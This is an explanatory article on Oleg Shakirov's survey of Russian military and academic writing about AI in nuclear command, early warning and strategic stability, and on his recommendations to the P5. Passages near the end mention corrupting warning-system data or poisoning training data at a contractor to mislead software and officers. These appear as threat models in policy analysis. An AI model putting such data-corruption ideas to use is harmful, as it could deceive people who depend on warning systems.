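# Oleg Shakirov on Russian military AI, nuclear stability and international rules

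## Who Oleg Shakirov is and what his work on AI consists of

Oleg Shakirov is a Russian researcher who works on cyber policy, arms control and Russian foreign policy. He spent much of his career at research institutes in Moscow and later became a doctoral student at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). His known work on artificial intelligence consists of one survey and a few social media posts from October 2025. The survey covers what Russian officers, military engineers and scholars of international relations have published about AI and nuclear forces. The European Leadership Network, a pan-European non-governmental organisation that works on security policy, published it in November 2023.

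### Career

Shakirov graduated from the International Faculty of South Ural State University in 2010 and took a master's degree at SAIS in 2015. From 2016 to 2019 he was an expert on foreign policy and security at the Center for Strategic Research, a Moscow policy institute. These dates come from *Shakirov, Oleg I*, an August 2021 profile by the PIR Center, a Moscow institute that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation. Alongside his other jobs, he was the PIR Center's contact person from 2017 for a network of think tanks around the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and in 2018 he worked on that network's project about the future of conventional arms control.

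When he appeared on Crisis Group's podcast *Russian Digital Diplomacy* (2020) in October 2020, he was a senior expert at the Center for Advanced Governance, also in Moscow, and a consultant at the PIR Center. By August 2021 he had moved to SearchInform, a Russian information-security company, as an analyst. He was still a PIR Center consultant and was also an expert of the Russian International Affairs Council. He spent the fall of 2022 as a visiting scholar at the Fletcher School of Tufts University, according to the European Leadership Network's undated profile, *Oleg Shakirov*. He still held the PIR Center and Council titles in March 2023, when the PIR Center (2023) reported on a seminar at which he gave the main talk.

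The later profile and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Oleg Shakirov*, both undated, list all the Moscow posts as past and describe him as a PhD student at SAIS, his latest known affiliation. He also worked at the Russian Diplomatic Academy, which belongs to the Foreign Ministry, but neither his Moscow profile nor the later ones give the year.

None of these jobs was in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology lists his interests as negotiations on cyber norms, arms control and the cyber side of the Russia-Ukraine war. On his Bluesky account, Shakirov (2025) describes his subjects as Russian foreign policy, cyber security and arms control. In October 2025 he was updating a list of about 190 reports on 55 hacking groups that target Russia. This is source-based work, much like the survey.

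Shakirov's AI survey follows fairly directly from this earlier work. *Дипломатия и защита критической инфраструктуры от киберугроз* ("Diplomacy and the protection of critical infrastructure from cyber threats"; Shakirov, 2021), a set of Russian-language slides, starts from the Geneva summit of June 2021, where President Biden gave the Russian side a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water supply, that he wanted both countries to treat as off-limits to attack. Two years later, among his proposals on AI, Shakirov asked states to discuss which parts of the nuclear enterprise should be off-limits to cyber attack. He seems to have come to AI as one more technology about which rival governments might agree on rules. That background is a strength when he writes about diplomacy, but he depends more on the engineers he reads when the question is whether a given algorithm would work in a radar station.

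### His writing on AI

| Date | Publisher | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2023 | European Leadership Network | Commissioned report, 38 pages | Russian literature on AI and nuclear forces |
| 28 October 2025 | Bluesky | Post | A draft UN resolution on human control of nuclear command systems |
| 31 October 2025 | Bluesky | Two posts | Drone warfare, and computing power as a source of state power |

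All of this is in English. His known Russian-language work, such as the 2021 slides, deals with cyber policy. His work on AI includes the report and the posts but no academic article in either language.

The items in the table are not equally strong evidence. The report quotes at length from published sources, so anyone who reads Russian can check the views Shakirov attributes to each author. It is good evidence of what people in Russia were arguing in print up to 2023. The post of 28 October names the states behind a draft, quotes a line and links to the document, which is the source to rely on. The post on computing power is two sentences of opinion with no figures, so it is evidence of what Shakirov thinks but a poor basis for any claim about how far Russia is behind.

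### Nuclear command, early warning and strategic stability

Readers of the survey need to know some terms. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. (Many specialists add communications and write NC3.) In an attack, the sequence would run roughly as follows. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine. Some minutes later the missile climbs above the horizon, radar detects it too, and computers at a command post calculate where it came from and where it will land. Officers judge whether it is an attack, a test, a space launch or a fault. They report to the political leaders, who decide whether to fire. If they decide to fire, an order goes to the crews. All of this has to happen within about half an hour, the time a land-based missile takes to fly between Russia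 and the United States.

The first part of the chain is the early-warning system, meaning the satellites, radars and command posts that detect a missile launch and assess whether it is an attack. Russia has had trouble with its satellites. The Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive*, which follows the hardware from outside, counted four working satellites in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. In December 2025 it judged the space segment to be in poor shape, though days later it added that the satellites might still be working. A country that has to wait for its radars has less time to respond, which makes software that reads the signals faster look attractive. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), accepts that AI may shorten the time needed to detect a threat and coordinate a response, but adds that the risk of miscalculation may rise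 if such tools push leaders towards faster reactions.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to enter an arms race. It depends on what each side believes about the other. A government that expects enough of its weapons to survive any attack can wait before responding to a warning. If it fears that a rival could find and destroy those weapons, or cut communications with their crews, waiting looks dangerous. AI can therefore affect stability without any role in launch orders, by changing how safe a government thinks its forces are.

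The terms "automated" and "automatic" are often confused in this field. An automated system needs a human action to complete its task, while an automatic one completes it alone. The survey *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* gives an example of an automated system. Radar equipment and command posts registered a missile launch, but personnel analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was valid. If the system's computers had passed a confirmed attack warning up the chain with nobody checking it, the system would have been automatic, at least for that step.

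Both "automatic" and "automated" can describe systems with or without AI. A very crude device can be automatic, and an automated system can contain a sophisticated neural network that only sorts signals for an officer. The distinction also doesn't establish how much the human action is worth, since an officer with twenty minutes and independent data is checking the machine, while one with thirty seconds and a single screen may just be accepting its output.

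The term "AI" also covers different technologies. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, explains that nuclear powers have used rule-based programs, which follow instructions people wrote in advance, in their command systems since the Cold War. These programs handle predictable inputs well but do worse in uncertain situations. Deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, instead adjusts many layers of artificial neurons to fit large amounts of data, and even its builders struggle to trace why it produced a given answer. So when one Russian author writes that the nuclear forces already use AI and another warns against introducing it, they may mean different technologies. Shakirov found that even discussions within one country seemed to lack a common language, and he proposed a shared glossary.

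### How the 2023 survey was made

The European Leadership Network wanted to know how the P5 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty) were using AI in nuclear command, or hoped to use it. Saltini, who ran the research, says that governments disclose little on the subject because it is so sensitive, and that the growing published literature deals mostly with the United States. The network therefore commissioned non-governmental experts to compile bibliographies on the other four countries.

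Shakirov wrote the paper on Russia. Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan wrote on China, according to a reading list of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Héloïse Fayet of the French institute Ifri wrote on France, and Saltini herself wrote on Britain. The papers have similar titles but use different types of source. The European Leadership Network's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) draws on official strategies and doctrines, while Shakirov worked mainly from journals. Comparing the two therefore partly means comparing a government's stated policy with a debate among specialists, so differences between them are weak evidence that the Russians are bolder or the French more careful.

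The four papers then became part of a diplomatic exercise. Their authors presented them at a first workshop, which looked for common ground among the five powers. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry joined a second workshop, which included two tabletop exercises on how a crisis might go if one side believed its adversary had put AI into its nuclear command. This diplomatic purpose partly explains why Shakirov's paper moves from a survey of literature to eight recommendations for governments.

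The US State Department funded the survey of Russian nuclear thinking through its Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. That is some reason to question the survey's framing, since the funder had an interest in which questions the project asked, and perhaps its recommendations. It is much less reason to doubt the quotations, which come from Russian publications. The network also states that the opinions are the author's own.

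*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) surveys two bodies of writing. Shakirov drew mainly on Russian military journals for the sections on early warning, the command of nuclear forces and auxiliary functions (tasks such as logistics, maintenance, communications and guarding, which support nuclear forces but do not include ordering a launch). He drew mainly on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. In places he added remarks by practitioners and policymakers. A claim in the survey may therefore come from Shakirov, an author he quotes or an official, and people who cite the paper second-hand for "the Russian position" can easily confuse these sources.

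Insiders often write the military half. Vasily Burenok, whom Shakirov counts among the most prominent authors on military AI, heads the Ministry of Defence's 46th Central Research Institute and is president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. The NATO Defense College says both organisations study how Russia should develop and buy future weapons. It also highlighted an article by Burenok on AI in the April 2021 issue of *Military Thought*, the armed forces' flagship journal. Such authors know a good deal about what the ministry wants, but they also have professional reasons to promote what their institutes study.

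Shakirov observes that the two expert communities behind this material "only occasionally overlap". Military authors concentrate on military and technical matters, while international relations scholars look at the same problems through diplomacy and politics. An engineer can therefore propose better software for assessing a missile launch without asking how Washington would react to it, and a scholar can warn that AI endangers stability without knowing which tasks the engineers have in mind. If military journals don't discuss a danger, that may only mean that their contributors consider it outside their field.

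It is harder to say how deep the split goes. It is Shakirov's judgement from reading both literatures, and his survey would tend to make the split look cleaner than it is, because it relies on one kind of journal for some topics and another kind for the rest. Some people write about topics on both sides. Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute for international relations, has written about AI in military logistics, missile-attack warning and the control of nuclear weapons, topics that Shakirov covers mainly through military journals.

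An annotated bibliography, in which a compiler selects publications and summarises or quotes each one, can show that an argument has been published, who makes it and in what terms, but not how common it is, because the entries are not a random sample. It also can't show what the armed forces have installed or are planning in secret. An officer may propose a system that is never funded, and a working system may never appear in a journal. Other methods do not easily close this gap. Observers can count satellites, but they cannot see what software runs in a command post. The Center for a New American Security wrote in *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) that it was difficult to tell even whether Russia's Ministry of Defence had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, despite the war's many witnesses. Stefanovich's wording has the same ambiguity. He writes that the Russian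 forces use such technologies or plan to use them, and for a nuclear warning system, an outsider would mostly want to know which of the two is true.

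## What Russian military authors want AI to do in the nuclear forces

The military authors in Shakirov's survey want AI to help with many tasks in the nuclear forces but want people to keep the launch decision. Software would plan supplies, predict breakdowns, analyze radar signals and prepare options for commanders, while people would judge whether an attack is real and whether to respond.

### What the ministry means by AI, and what it has set up

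The Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, officially define military AI as a field of research in which models, systems and devices imitate human perception and logical inference in military affairs. Stefanovich, whose article on the subject Shakirov quotes, takes this definition from the branch's encyclopaedia. For the missile forces, the field includes decision-support systems, missile guidance and expert systems, which store specialists' knowledge in a structured form, apply it to practical problems and can explain how they reached their answers.

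Burenok, the head of the Ministry of Defence's 46th Central Research Institute, defines AI by intuition, adaptability and self-learning, according to *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), a comparison of Russian and Chinese military writing. Expert systems that run on fixed rules don't learn, so much of what the encyclopaedia counts as AI would not meet his definition. The difference affects how to read one of Stefanovich's stronger statements, that elements of AI already support management decisions about the strategic nuclear forces. This is easy to believe under the encyclopaedia's definition but would be a much bigger claim under Burenok's, and Stefanovich names no learning system in service.

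In the European Leadership Network survey, Shakirov quotes Burenok's conclusion that AI is becoming "one of the main venues for scientific and technological progress". Puranen and Kukkola found a stronger claim by other Russian authors, that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective. That range reads more like advocacy than an estimate, because it comes without a named weapon or a measure of effectiveness.

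The ministry opened ERA, a military technology park, in 2018, and Stefanovich lists neural networks and intelligent data processing among its priorities. ERA has since adopted Platform-GNS, Russian software for training neural networks to recognise objects, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, an undated study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Defence companies and ministry organisations get the software free. In 2021 the government made AI a priority of the state armaments programme, and in 2022 the ministry adopted a concept for the use of AI in the armed forces.

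Puranen and Kukkola cite Shakirov's survey rather than the 2022 concept itself. They use his work as a source on an event inside the ministry and rely much less on his reading of the nuclear debate. This is reasonable, but the citation supports only the claim that the concept exists and leaves open whether it covers nuclear command.

### Supplies and spare parts

The most concrete proposals concern auxiliary functions. In 2015 A. V. Isayev and three co-authors published a model of an automated supply-management system for groups of mobile missile launchers. These units are hard to supply in a war because they survive by moving and hiding, and an enemy may jam or intercept their requests for fuel or parts. Stefanovich reports estimates that the system could improve the quality of control, make communications more stable under electronic warfare and significantly reduce the amount of information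 units transmit.

These results come from a model, not a trial with a missile regiment, so they depend on the modellers' assumptions about jamming and message traffic. The reduction in traffic is probably the most reliable result, because a program that tracks consumption can send a short update where an officer would send a full report. But the program doesn't need machine learning to do that, so the proposal is better evidence of interest in automation than of interest in AI in Burenok's sense.

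A 2018 proposal by O. V. Gaivoronsky and two colleagues does use a neural network, to predict how much working life remains in the components of missile systems. Their method determines how significant each measurable sign of a component's condition is and weights it accordingly in the forecast. The Strategic Missile Forces have a lot of old equipment and have repeatedly extended the service life of their missiles. A good forecast would let crews replace parts before they fail and leave sound ones alone.

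The researchers confirmed that the model worked in a full-scale experiment on air-conditioning equipment. That is a fair first test, but air conditioners run for long hours and engineers can let them break, which produces the failure records that a network needs. Such records would be harder to get for missiles, which stand ready for years and which nobody runs to failure. The survey repeats Stefanovich's description of the model word for word, so the two publications amount to one source.

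Shakirov asks governments to study how AI in auxiliary systems might affect functions critical to nuclear command, according to the European Leadership Network's summary of his paper. If a maintenance program wrongly marked thirty launchers as unfit, it would change what the commander thinks he can fire, and perhaps how long he thinks he can wait, even though the program was given no role in launch decisions.

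Stefanovich's own list also goes well beyond supporting human decisions. He calls targeting the most promising area for machine learning, because image-processing software can identify targets, locate their vulnerable parts and help distribute warheads among them. He also expects AI on board the weapons. The Avangard, a hypersonic glide vehicle, needs autonomous guidance because it is extremely hard to guide from outside during flight. He also discusses "smart" decoys to defeat missile defences, and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He thinks AI is very useful for Poseidon, but also very dangerous if the drone gets out of control. The formula "AI supports, people decide" fits these cases only in a narrow sense, because a person decides to launch and software then controls much of what the weapon does.

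### Reading the warning

Support for early warning comes closest to the launch decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that the main event that would lead to a Russian strike is the start of an enemy attack, which officers establish by detecting missile launches. An error at this stage therefore directly affects the most important judgement in the system, whether an attack has begun. Russia has also had to make this judgement with poor equipment. After the Soviet collapse, several early-warning radars were outside Russian territory and most of the satellites were at or near the end of their lives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2019).

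Stefanovich names two main tasks for AI in this part of the chain: threat assessment and damage prediction. Software would help officers understand the scale and source of an attack and the possible intentions behind it, and quickly develop a response. If the attack were real, the software would help move forces out of the way of incoming weapons and improve the plan for retaliation.

Determining an attack's scale and source is largely a matter of physics, and engineers can test software for this on ordinary missile tests and space launches. Determining the intention behind an attack is much harder, because there is no collection of past nuclear attacks from which a network could learn what a limited or accidental strike looks like. SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* lists unreliable output among the factors that may slow the adoption of AI in nuclear systems, and I expect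 it to matter most for judging intention.

Russian specialists' own ratings are consistent with this. On a technology readiness scale from 1 (early research) to 9 (proven in operation), they place computer vision and signal analysis at 6 to 9, according to CSIS. It also reports that automated systems already use neural networks to recognise radar and underwater sound signals in real time. The specialists rate software that works with text, which higher-level decision support needs, at only 1 to 3. These ratings cover the armed forces as a whole, not the nuclear forces specifically. If they also hold for the nuclear forces, AI there is much closer to being ready to process radar signals than to advise commanders on what the signals mean.

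### Perimeter and the case for a human decision

The basic argument for keeping people in charge is that a mistaken launch cannot be undone. Russian personnel have acted on this principle at least once, when they had to confirm a launch described in Shakirov's survey. The case shows that the procedure existed and that staff used it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, because Russia was not under attack and a slow answer would have done no harm.

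Outside analysts describe the ministry's general policy similarly. In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) writes that the ministry sees AI as a decision-making tool and uses "human in the loop" as its guide for research and development. Saltini found that all five recognised nuclear powers support keeping humans in the loop, though they may mean different things by it.

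The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, during the Cold War so that it could still retaliate if an attack killed or cut off its leaders. Stefanovich says that Perimeter could in theory issue and execute launch orders fully autonomously, but that a human always remains in the chain. He suggests that it may be more accurate to see Perimeter and its signal rockets as one more circuit for commanding the nuclear forces. That would make the system automated, not automatic, in the terms used earlier.

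Stefanovich also warns that fully automating a retaliatory strike is technically feasible, and that the idea of delegating authority to machines in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. He does not report a plan to do this. The human role is therefore a policy that a government could reverse. The pressure to reverse it would come at a bad time, for example when Moscow feared that a rival's AI could help destroy its forces before anyone gave the order to retaliate.

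Bendett takes a more hopeful view of Perimeter, arguing in a paper that Fox News covered that the system's continued existence implies a preference for semiautomatic over fully automated systems. That inference seems weak. A government might keep Perimeter because it values the human step, but it might equally do so because it fears losing its leaders in a first strike or because replacing the system would be expensive.

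### Whether human approval is a real check

Stefanovich sees a much greater threat in a scenario that requires no change of policy. Officers stay in every position and keep all their formal powers, but they come to judge the situation solely from a machine's conclusions. He notes that this also makes a hostile attack on the information systems that supply the data more dangerous. An intruder who corrupts the data could then mislead both the software and the officer.

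How well an officer guards against false warnings depends on his independence from the software, which an organisation chart doesn't show. In a hypothetical case, software wrongly confirms an attack in one of every 1,000 alarms. If the officer has separate data and enough time, he catches 99 of every 100 such errors, so a false warning gets past both of them once in 100,000 alarms. If he has only the software's own display, he has little reason to doubt it and catches perhaps one error in ten. A false warning then gets through about once in 1,100 alarms, which is hardly better than with no officer.

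Some dependence on machines is unavoidable, because officers have never seen a missile attack directly and computers have processed radar signals for them for decades. A good program may well make fewer errors than a tired duty officer. But a neural network's answers are so hard to trace that an officer who doubts one may have only the network's record to go on, and there is no such record for a real nuclear attack.

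Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out American definitions under which nuclear decision-making includes assessment, review and consultation, and technical systems are the means of carrying out those functions. By that standard, software that assesses an attack takes part in the decision, even if a president or general gives the order. CSIS describes Russian plans for the conventional forces that raise a similar problem. An "intelligent" subsystem would forecast an army's rate of advance and losses, then develop courses of action for both sides, so the commander would choose mostly from options the software had prepared.

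*Waltzing into uncertainty* argues that automated threat detection and faster decisions challenge the assumption that human rationality can ensure restraint. The Economist also warns that when AI-equipped armies clash, machines may act faster than people can judge the consequences, according to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026).

The military authors in the survey want AI largely because, they say, commanders get more data than they can handle with their current systems, and the data are too varied and contradictory. This is a good reason to want the software, but it may also make the human check weak, because an officer who can't process the raw data in time can't use them to verify the machine's answer in time either. A second warning system that works on a different principle would help, as would rules that let an officer reject a warning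 without having to prove it false, but a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't guarantee either safeguard.

### Russian command systems since the survey

Research since 2023 mostly supports the survey's account of what the military says it wants, and adds much detail on why the military has struggled to build it. A CSIS study that drew on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels found that doctrine still gives AI a supporting role and leaves formal authority with commanders. It also found that the defense ministry has shifted its effort from one comprehensive automated command system to narrower programs for the front in Ukraine.

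The forces reportedly used the earlier Unified Tactical-Level Control System in exercises in 2016, and it entered production by 2018, but reports from the field described unreliable data links, poor integration between units and weak resistance to electronic warfare. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. The ministry relies on state institutes that are good at missiles and other hardware but lack the people and methods for modern software. Developers often start work with incomplete information, some of it collected on paper questionnaires.

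The tools that have worked came largely from outside those institutes. Glaz/Groza, a set of programs of unknown origin, turns drone footage into coordinates and then into firing data for artillery. An operator marks a target, the software calculates the range and elevation, a gun fires, and the operator marks where the shell landed so that the software can correct the aim. CSIS estimates that this cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes.

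Gun crews' use of such software doesn't show how nuclear command will use AI. A gun crew learns within minutes whether the software was right, and a bad calculation usually only wastes some shells. Nuclear forces get no such feedback, and their commanders have good reason to refuse a program from an anonymous developer. CSIS found no certified, military-grade AI tools for text analysis in operational use, even though officers spend more than 55 percent of their planning time on documents. Russian developers can adapt foreign models whose weights are public, so certification and secure deployment may hold the forces back as much as the quality of the models.

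The missile forces are still interested in AI. Their academy planned a conference for October 2024 on managing complex systems with "intelligent technologies", with sessions on communications and autonomous control, according to a notice from the Institute of Control Sciences. Officials have also become more confident about AI in general. In June 2026 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told graduating officers that the forces were introducing AI, robotics and integrated control systems, according to the magazine Profil. In October the state broadcaster RT reported that signals troops in the Moscow Military District were using AI to plan and run communications networks. In November Kommersant published an interview with Deputy Defence Minister Dmitry Shcherbinin under the headline "AI has already become a factor of military superiority". These three reports are weak evidence about nuclear command,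 because they concern the armed forces at large and officials have an interest in sounding successful.

Puranen and Kukkola's comparison of Russia with China helps to show which parts of the Russian position are peculiar to Russia. They examined military and academic writing from both countries, published between January 2014 and October 2024, and identified the assumptions shared within each country's debate. Authors in both countries expect AI to speed up command and put more robots on the battlefield. Chinese authors work within a concept of warfare that the Communist Party and the army have officially approved, while the Russian debate is more varied and contested. Russian authors also tie AI more closely to national sovereignty, and some present it as a cheap way to offset a richer opponent's strengths.

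Chinese and Russian authors describe similar forms of human control, in which a commander sets broad objectives and chooses among plans that software proposes. Among the Chinese authors, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng look further ahead to a distant phase in which artificial general intelligence takes charge of whole formations and decides on operations independently. Russian authors tend to be more cautious about timing, and expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop. But some of them claim that AI can make decisions on incomplete information during a war. That claim is hard to reconcile with the promise that machines will only advise, since it removes one of the main practical reasons for keeping the decision with people.

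## Whether AI threatens nuclear stability, and what Shakirov proposes

The international relations scholars in Shakirov's survey discuss how rivals would react to military AI, while the engineers tend not to. According to the European Leadership Network's summary, the debate leans towards the view that AI is destabilising, although some Russian authors think it could strengthen deterrence. Shakirov makes eight recommendations to the P5, most of which would be useful whichever view is right.

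### Why some Russian authors expect AI to be destabilising

Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian researcher of military technology, reportedly argued in 2018 that AI blurs the line between nuclear and conventional missions. Armies might use nuclear weapons for battlefield tasks and conventional ones for strategic tasks, such as destroying missile launchers. In articles that the NATO Defense College reviewed, Russian military leaders similarly implied that long-range conventional weapons could take over many functions that only strategic nuclear weapons could once perform. They also expected AI to double the accuracy of Russian strikes.

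The danger is that a government under conventional attack may not know whether it is losing a battle or its nuclear deterrent. The PIR Center adds that new conventional weapons supplement nuclear ones rather than replace them, which makes escalation towards nuclear use more gradual and could make countries more comfortable with it. The new weapons also let countries without nuclear weapons, such as South Korea with its large missile arsenal, play a part in strategic warfare. Any accurate long-range missile has these effects, so AI would be making an existing problem worse.

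A more specific fear is that AI could help an attacker find Russia's mobile launchers and hit them with swarms. AI could search satellite and drone images for the launchers much faster than people can. A swarm of cruise missiles or drones could then share sensor data and reassign targets when defenders shoot some of them down. Russian planners were already worried about this sort of attack. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a paper from a British defence institute, finds that Russian strategy is changing partly because of a perceived growth in the US capacity to strike nuclear forces with a combination of conventional and nuclear weapons.

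Part of this has happened since Shakirov wrote, although the attacker was Ukraine. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. It isn't clear how much the damage depended on AI, since a radar station is a large, fixed target. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, which is some evidence against the idea that an attack on nuclear forces leads quickly to nuclear war. But the same attacks would be much more alarming at the start of a crisis with the United States than they were years into the war with Ukraine.

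Researchers at the defence ministry reportedly also see a risk that AI gives a government an illusion of assured superiority. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with three warheads each, and its rival believes its AI software can help find and destroy 95 of them. Fifteen warheads would then survive, enough to destroy several large cities, but sixty would survive if the software found only 80 launchers. The rival could hardly discover its mistake in peacetime, because crews would hide from a real attack in ways they don't reveal in an exercise. The belief alone could therefore be dangerous, even if AI never made a disarming strike possible.

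### The case that AI could make deterrence more stable

The same researchers also reportedly described a better outcome, universal deterrence, in which AI leads to complete strategic stability. The best argument for this is that software could filter out false signals, keep communications working under jamming and guard launchers against saboteurs. If each side had such software, neither would gain much from a surprise attack. Saltini also accepts that faster analysis could reduce ambiguity in a crisis and create openings for de-escalation if the systems are reliable and transparent, though in 2023 she thought they were not.

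The same technology can also both weaken and strengthen nuclear stability. PIR Center's *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons* makes this point about hypersonic missiles, which threaten an opponent's nuclear forces but also strengthen deterrence because they can get through missile defences. Similarly, an AI program that finds launchers in satellite images could help their owner identify hiding places that are too easy to spot.

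AI's effect on nuclear stability probably depends a lot on which uses the other side notices. A better-guarded launcher or a cleaner radar signal is nearly invisible from abroad, while a new strike drone appears in parades and budgets, so governments will tend to hear about their rivals' threatening uses and miss the reassuring ones. The pessimists also have better evidence for now, since drones have hit warning radars and the optimists can't point to a comparable case in which AI calmed a nuclear crisis.

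### Poseidon and the "security equation"

Russian authors also disagree about Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin presented in 2018. Tselitskiy reportedly thinks it has started a new underwater arms race. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and missile specialist, reportedly objects that it intensifies the nuclear arms race while adding little to the deterrence Russia already gets from its missiles, submarines and bombers. The case for Poseidon is that missile defences can't stop it and that a drone in the deep ocean might survive a first strike. Anyone who takes the swarm threat seriously has more reason to want such a weapon. But Dvorkin's argument seems stronger as long as the missile submarines Russia already has at sea can survive.

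Radio signals travel badly through seawater, so an underwater drone such as Poseidon would have to do much of its navigation autonomously on a voyage of thousands of kilometres, and its operators might struggle to call it back. Russia announced another Poseidon test in autumn 2025. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Debates on Dynamite* treats that season's tests and exercises as little more than routine maintenance of deterrence, but Su and colleagues think Poseidon's alleged development raises clear concerns.

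Official Russian policy in 2021 was to put all such weapons into one negotiation. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, reportedly proposed a new "security equation" that would bring AI, outer space and cyberspace into arms control talks. This makes sense if the threats are connected, since a limit on missiles achieves less when drones can do the same job. But the proposal committed Russia to nothing specific on AI, and a negotiation on so many subjects gives each side many ways to block it.

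### The eight recommendations

Shakirov first proposes adding a section on AI or, more broadly, on the security of command and control to the P5's joint glossary of key nuclear terms. Officials would have to write down what they mean by phrases such as "human in the loop". This would take few resources, but it wouldn't be easy. Su and colleagues point out that the United States prefers to speak of human "judgement" over conventional weapons and demands a human in the loop for nuclear ones. A glossary could at least record such differences.

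His second recommendation, fear-mapping, responds to debates he thinks are "infected with fears of the worst possible scenarios". Governments would list everything they are afraid AI might do to nuclear command, analyse each fear and look for ways to avoid the danger. They would also have to decide how much to reveal, because an enemy could exploit a detailed account of how their warning systems might fail.

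He also asks states to trace how AI in auxiliary systems could affect critical ones. Each government could do most of this in private by listing which command functions rely on data from maintenance, logistics or guarding software. It could then share its method without the results. This would help test schemes that rank AI by the system it is used in. Saltini's framework, for example, rates monitoring equipment health as low-impact and logistics as moderate. Either rating looks too low for a maintenance program that could wrongly mark launchers as unfit.

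Because there are no settled ways to test AI for nuclear use, Shakirov wants states to study how fields with more mature risk assessment and safety audits establish confidence in a system's workings. Civil aviation would be an obvious example, with its outside certification and near-miss reporting. However, aviation auditors learn from millions of flights, and there have been very few nuclear crises, so the methods for documenting and testing software would probably transfer better than the accident statistics.

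Because the debate focuses on dangers, Shakirov also wants states to look for stabilising uses. They might, for instance, use data from several countries to test software that distinguishes space launches from missile attacks. A joint test would also address the visibility problem, because each side would see the other working on something reassuring.

Another recommendation is that states analyse how far AI-enabled conventional weapons add to instability and what to do about it. It addresses in particular the fear in Russian literature that drones could target nuclear forces or their command infrastructure. The attacks on Russian radars have made this more urgent than it was in 2023, but they also show a weakness in choosing the P5 as the forum. Ukraine, which sent the drones, isn't a member, so a rule among the five wouldn't have bound it.

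Non-interference, the most ambitious item, is discussed at more length below. The last recommendation is regular meetings that include AI practitioners. Saltini found general confusion in the policy community about what AI is, so engineers would help. But people who build commercial models rarely know how nuclear command works, and those who do know usually can't talk about it.

### Fear-mapping a false launch warning

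Take the fear that a warning system reports an American missile attack that isn't happening and Russia retaliates. The participants would first list what could produce the false report. For each cause they would then look for the point at which a person could still stop the process, and finally for a measure that makes stopping it more likely. The result might look like this:

| Possible cause | Where a person can stop it | Measure |
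|---|---|---|
| A satellite mistakes sunlight or another natural event for a rocket engine | The duty officer, when radar shows nothing | Require confirmation from a different type of sensor |
| A research rocket looks like a missile | The duty officer, by checking launch notices | Send notices straight to the warning centre |
| The software misreads a signal unlike its training data | The duty officer, if he can see the raw data | Run an older rule-based program alongside it and flag disagreements |
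| An intruder has corrupted the data | Security staff, or an officer with a separate feed | Keep the two feeds on separate networks and call the other side on the hotline |
| The officer trusts the software too much | The commander who receives his report | Run drills with false alarms and have officers record their own view first |

Some of these causes have occurred before. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In 1995 a Russian radar crew detected a Norwegian research rocket but hadn't received Norway's advance notice of the launch. The participants in Saltini's tabletop exercises also wanted separate early-warning systems that don't all rely on the same AI data, and many went back to traditional systems during the simulated crisis.

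The measures in the table also take time. Waiting for radar may take ten minutes or more of a half-hour flight, and a missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time. During fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to a Pakistani prime-ministerial adviser cited by Su and colleagues. Hardly any human check in the table would work at that speed. In such cases, the useful measures are those taken beforehand, such as keeping missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads away from the other side's command centres.

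### Non-interference, from satellites to software

The non-interference rule comes from Cold War arms control. Neither superpower would let the other inspect freely, so each checked compliance from outside with satellites, radars and other equipment, known in treaties as national technical means of verification. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they promised not to interfere with this equipment when the other side used it lawfully. Shakirov notes that experts have since considered extending the promise to cyber attacks, non-military assets in space and more countries. He doesn't draft a new rule, but he asks the P5 to discuss whether the promise could also cover AI in the nuclear enterprise, for instance by declaring some targets off-limits to cyber attack.

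The old promise worked partly because each side wanted its own satellites left alone and usually knew when someone was blinding them. But the victim of a software intrusion may not notice it for months. A spy reading files on a network can look the same as a saboteur planning to disable it, until the saboteur acts. The attacker may also work through a third country. An intruder could even corrupt training data at a contractor's office years before the military installs the system, and it would be hard to say whether that office belongs to the nuclear enterprise.

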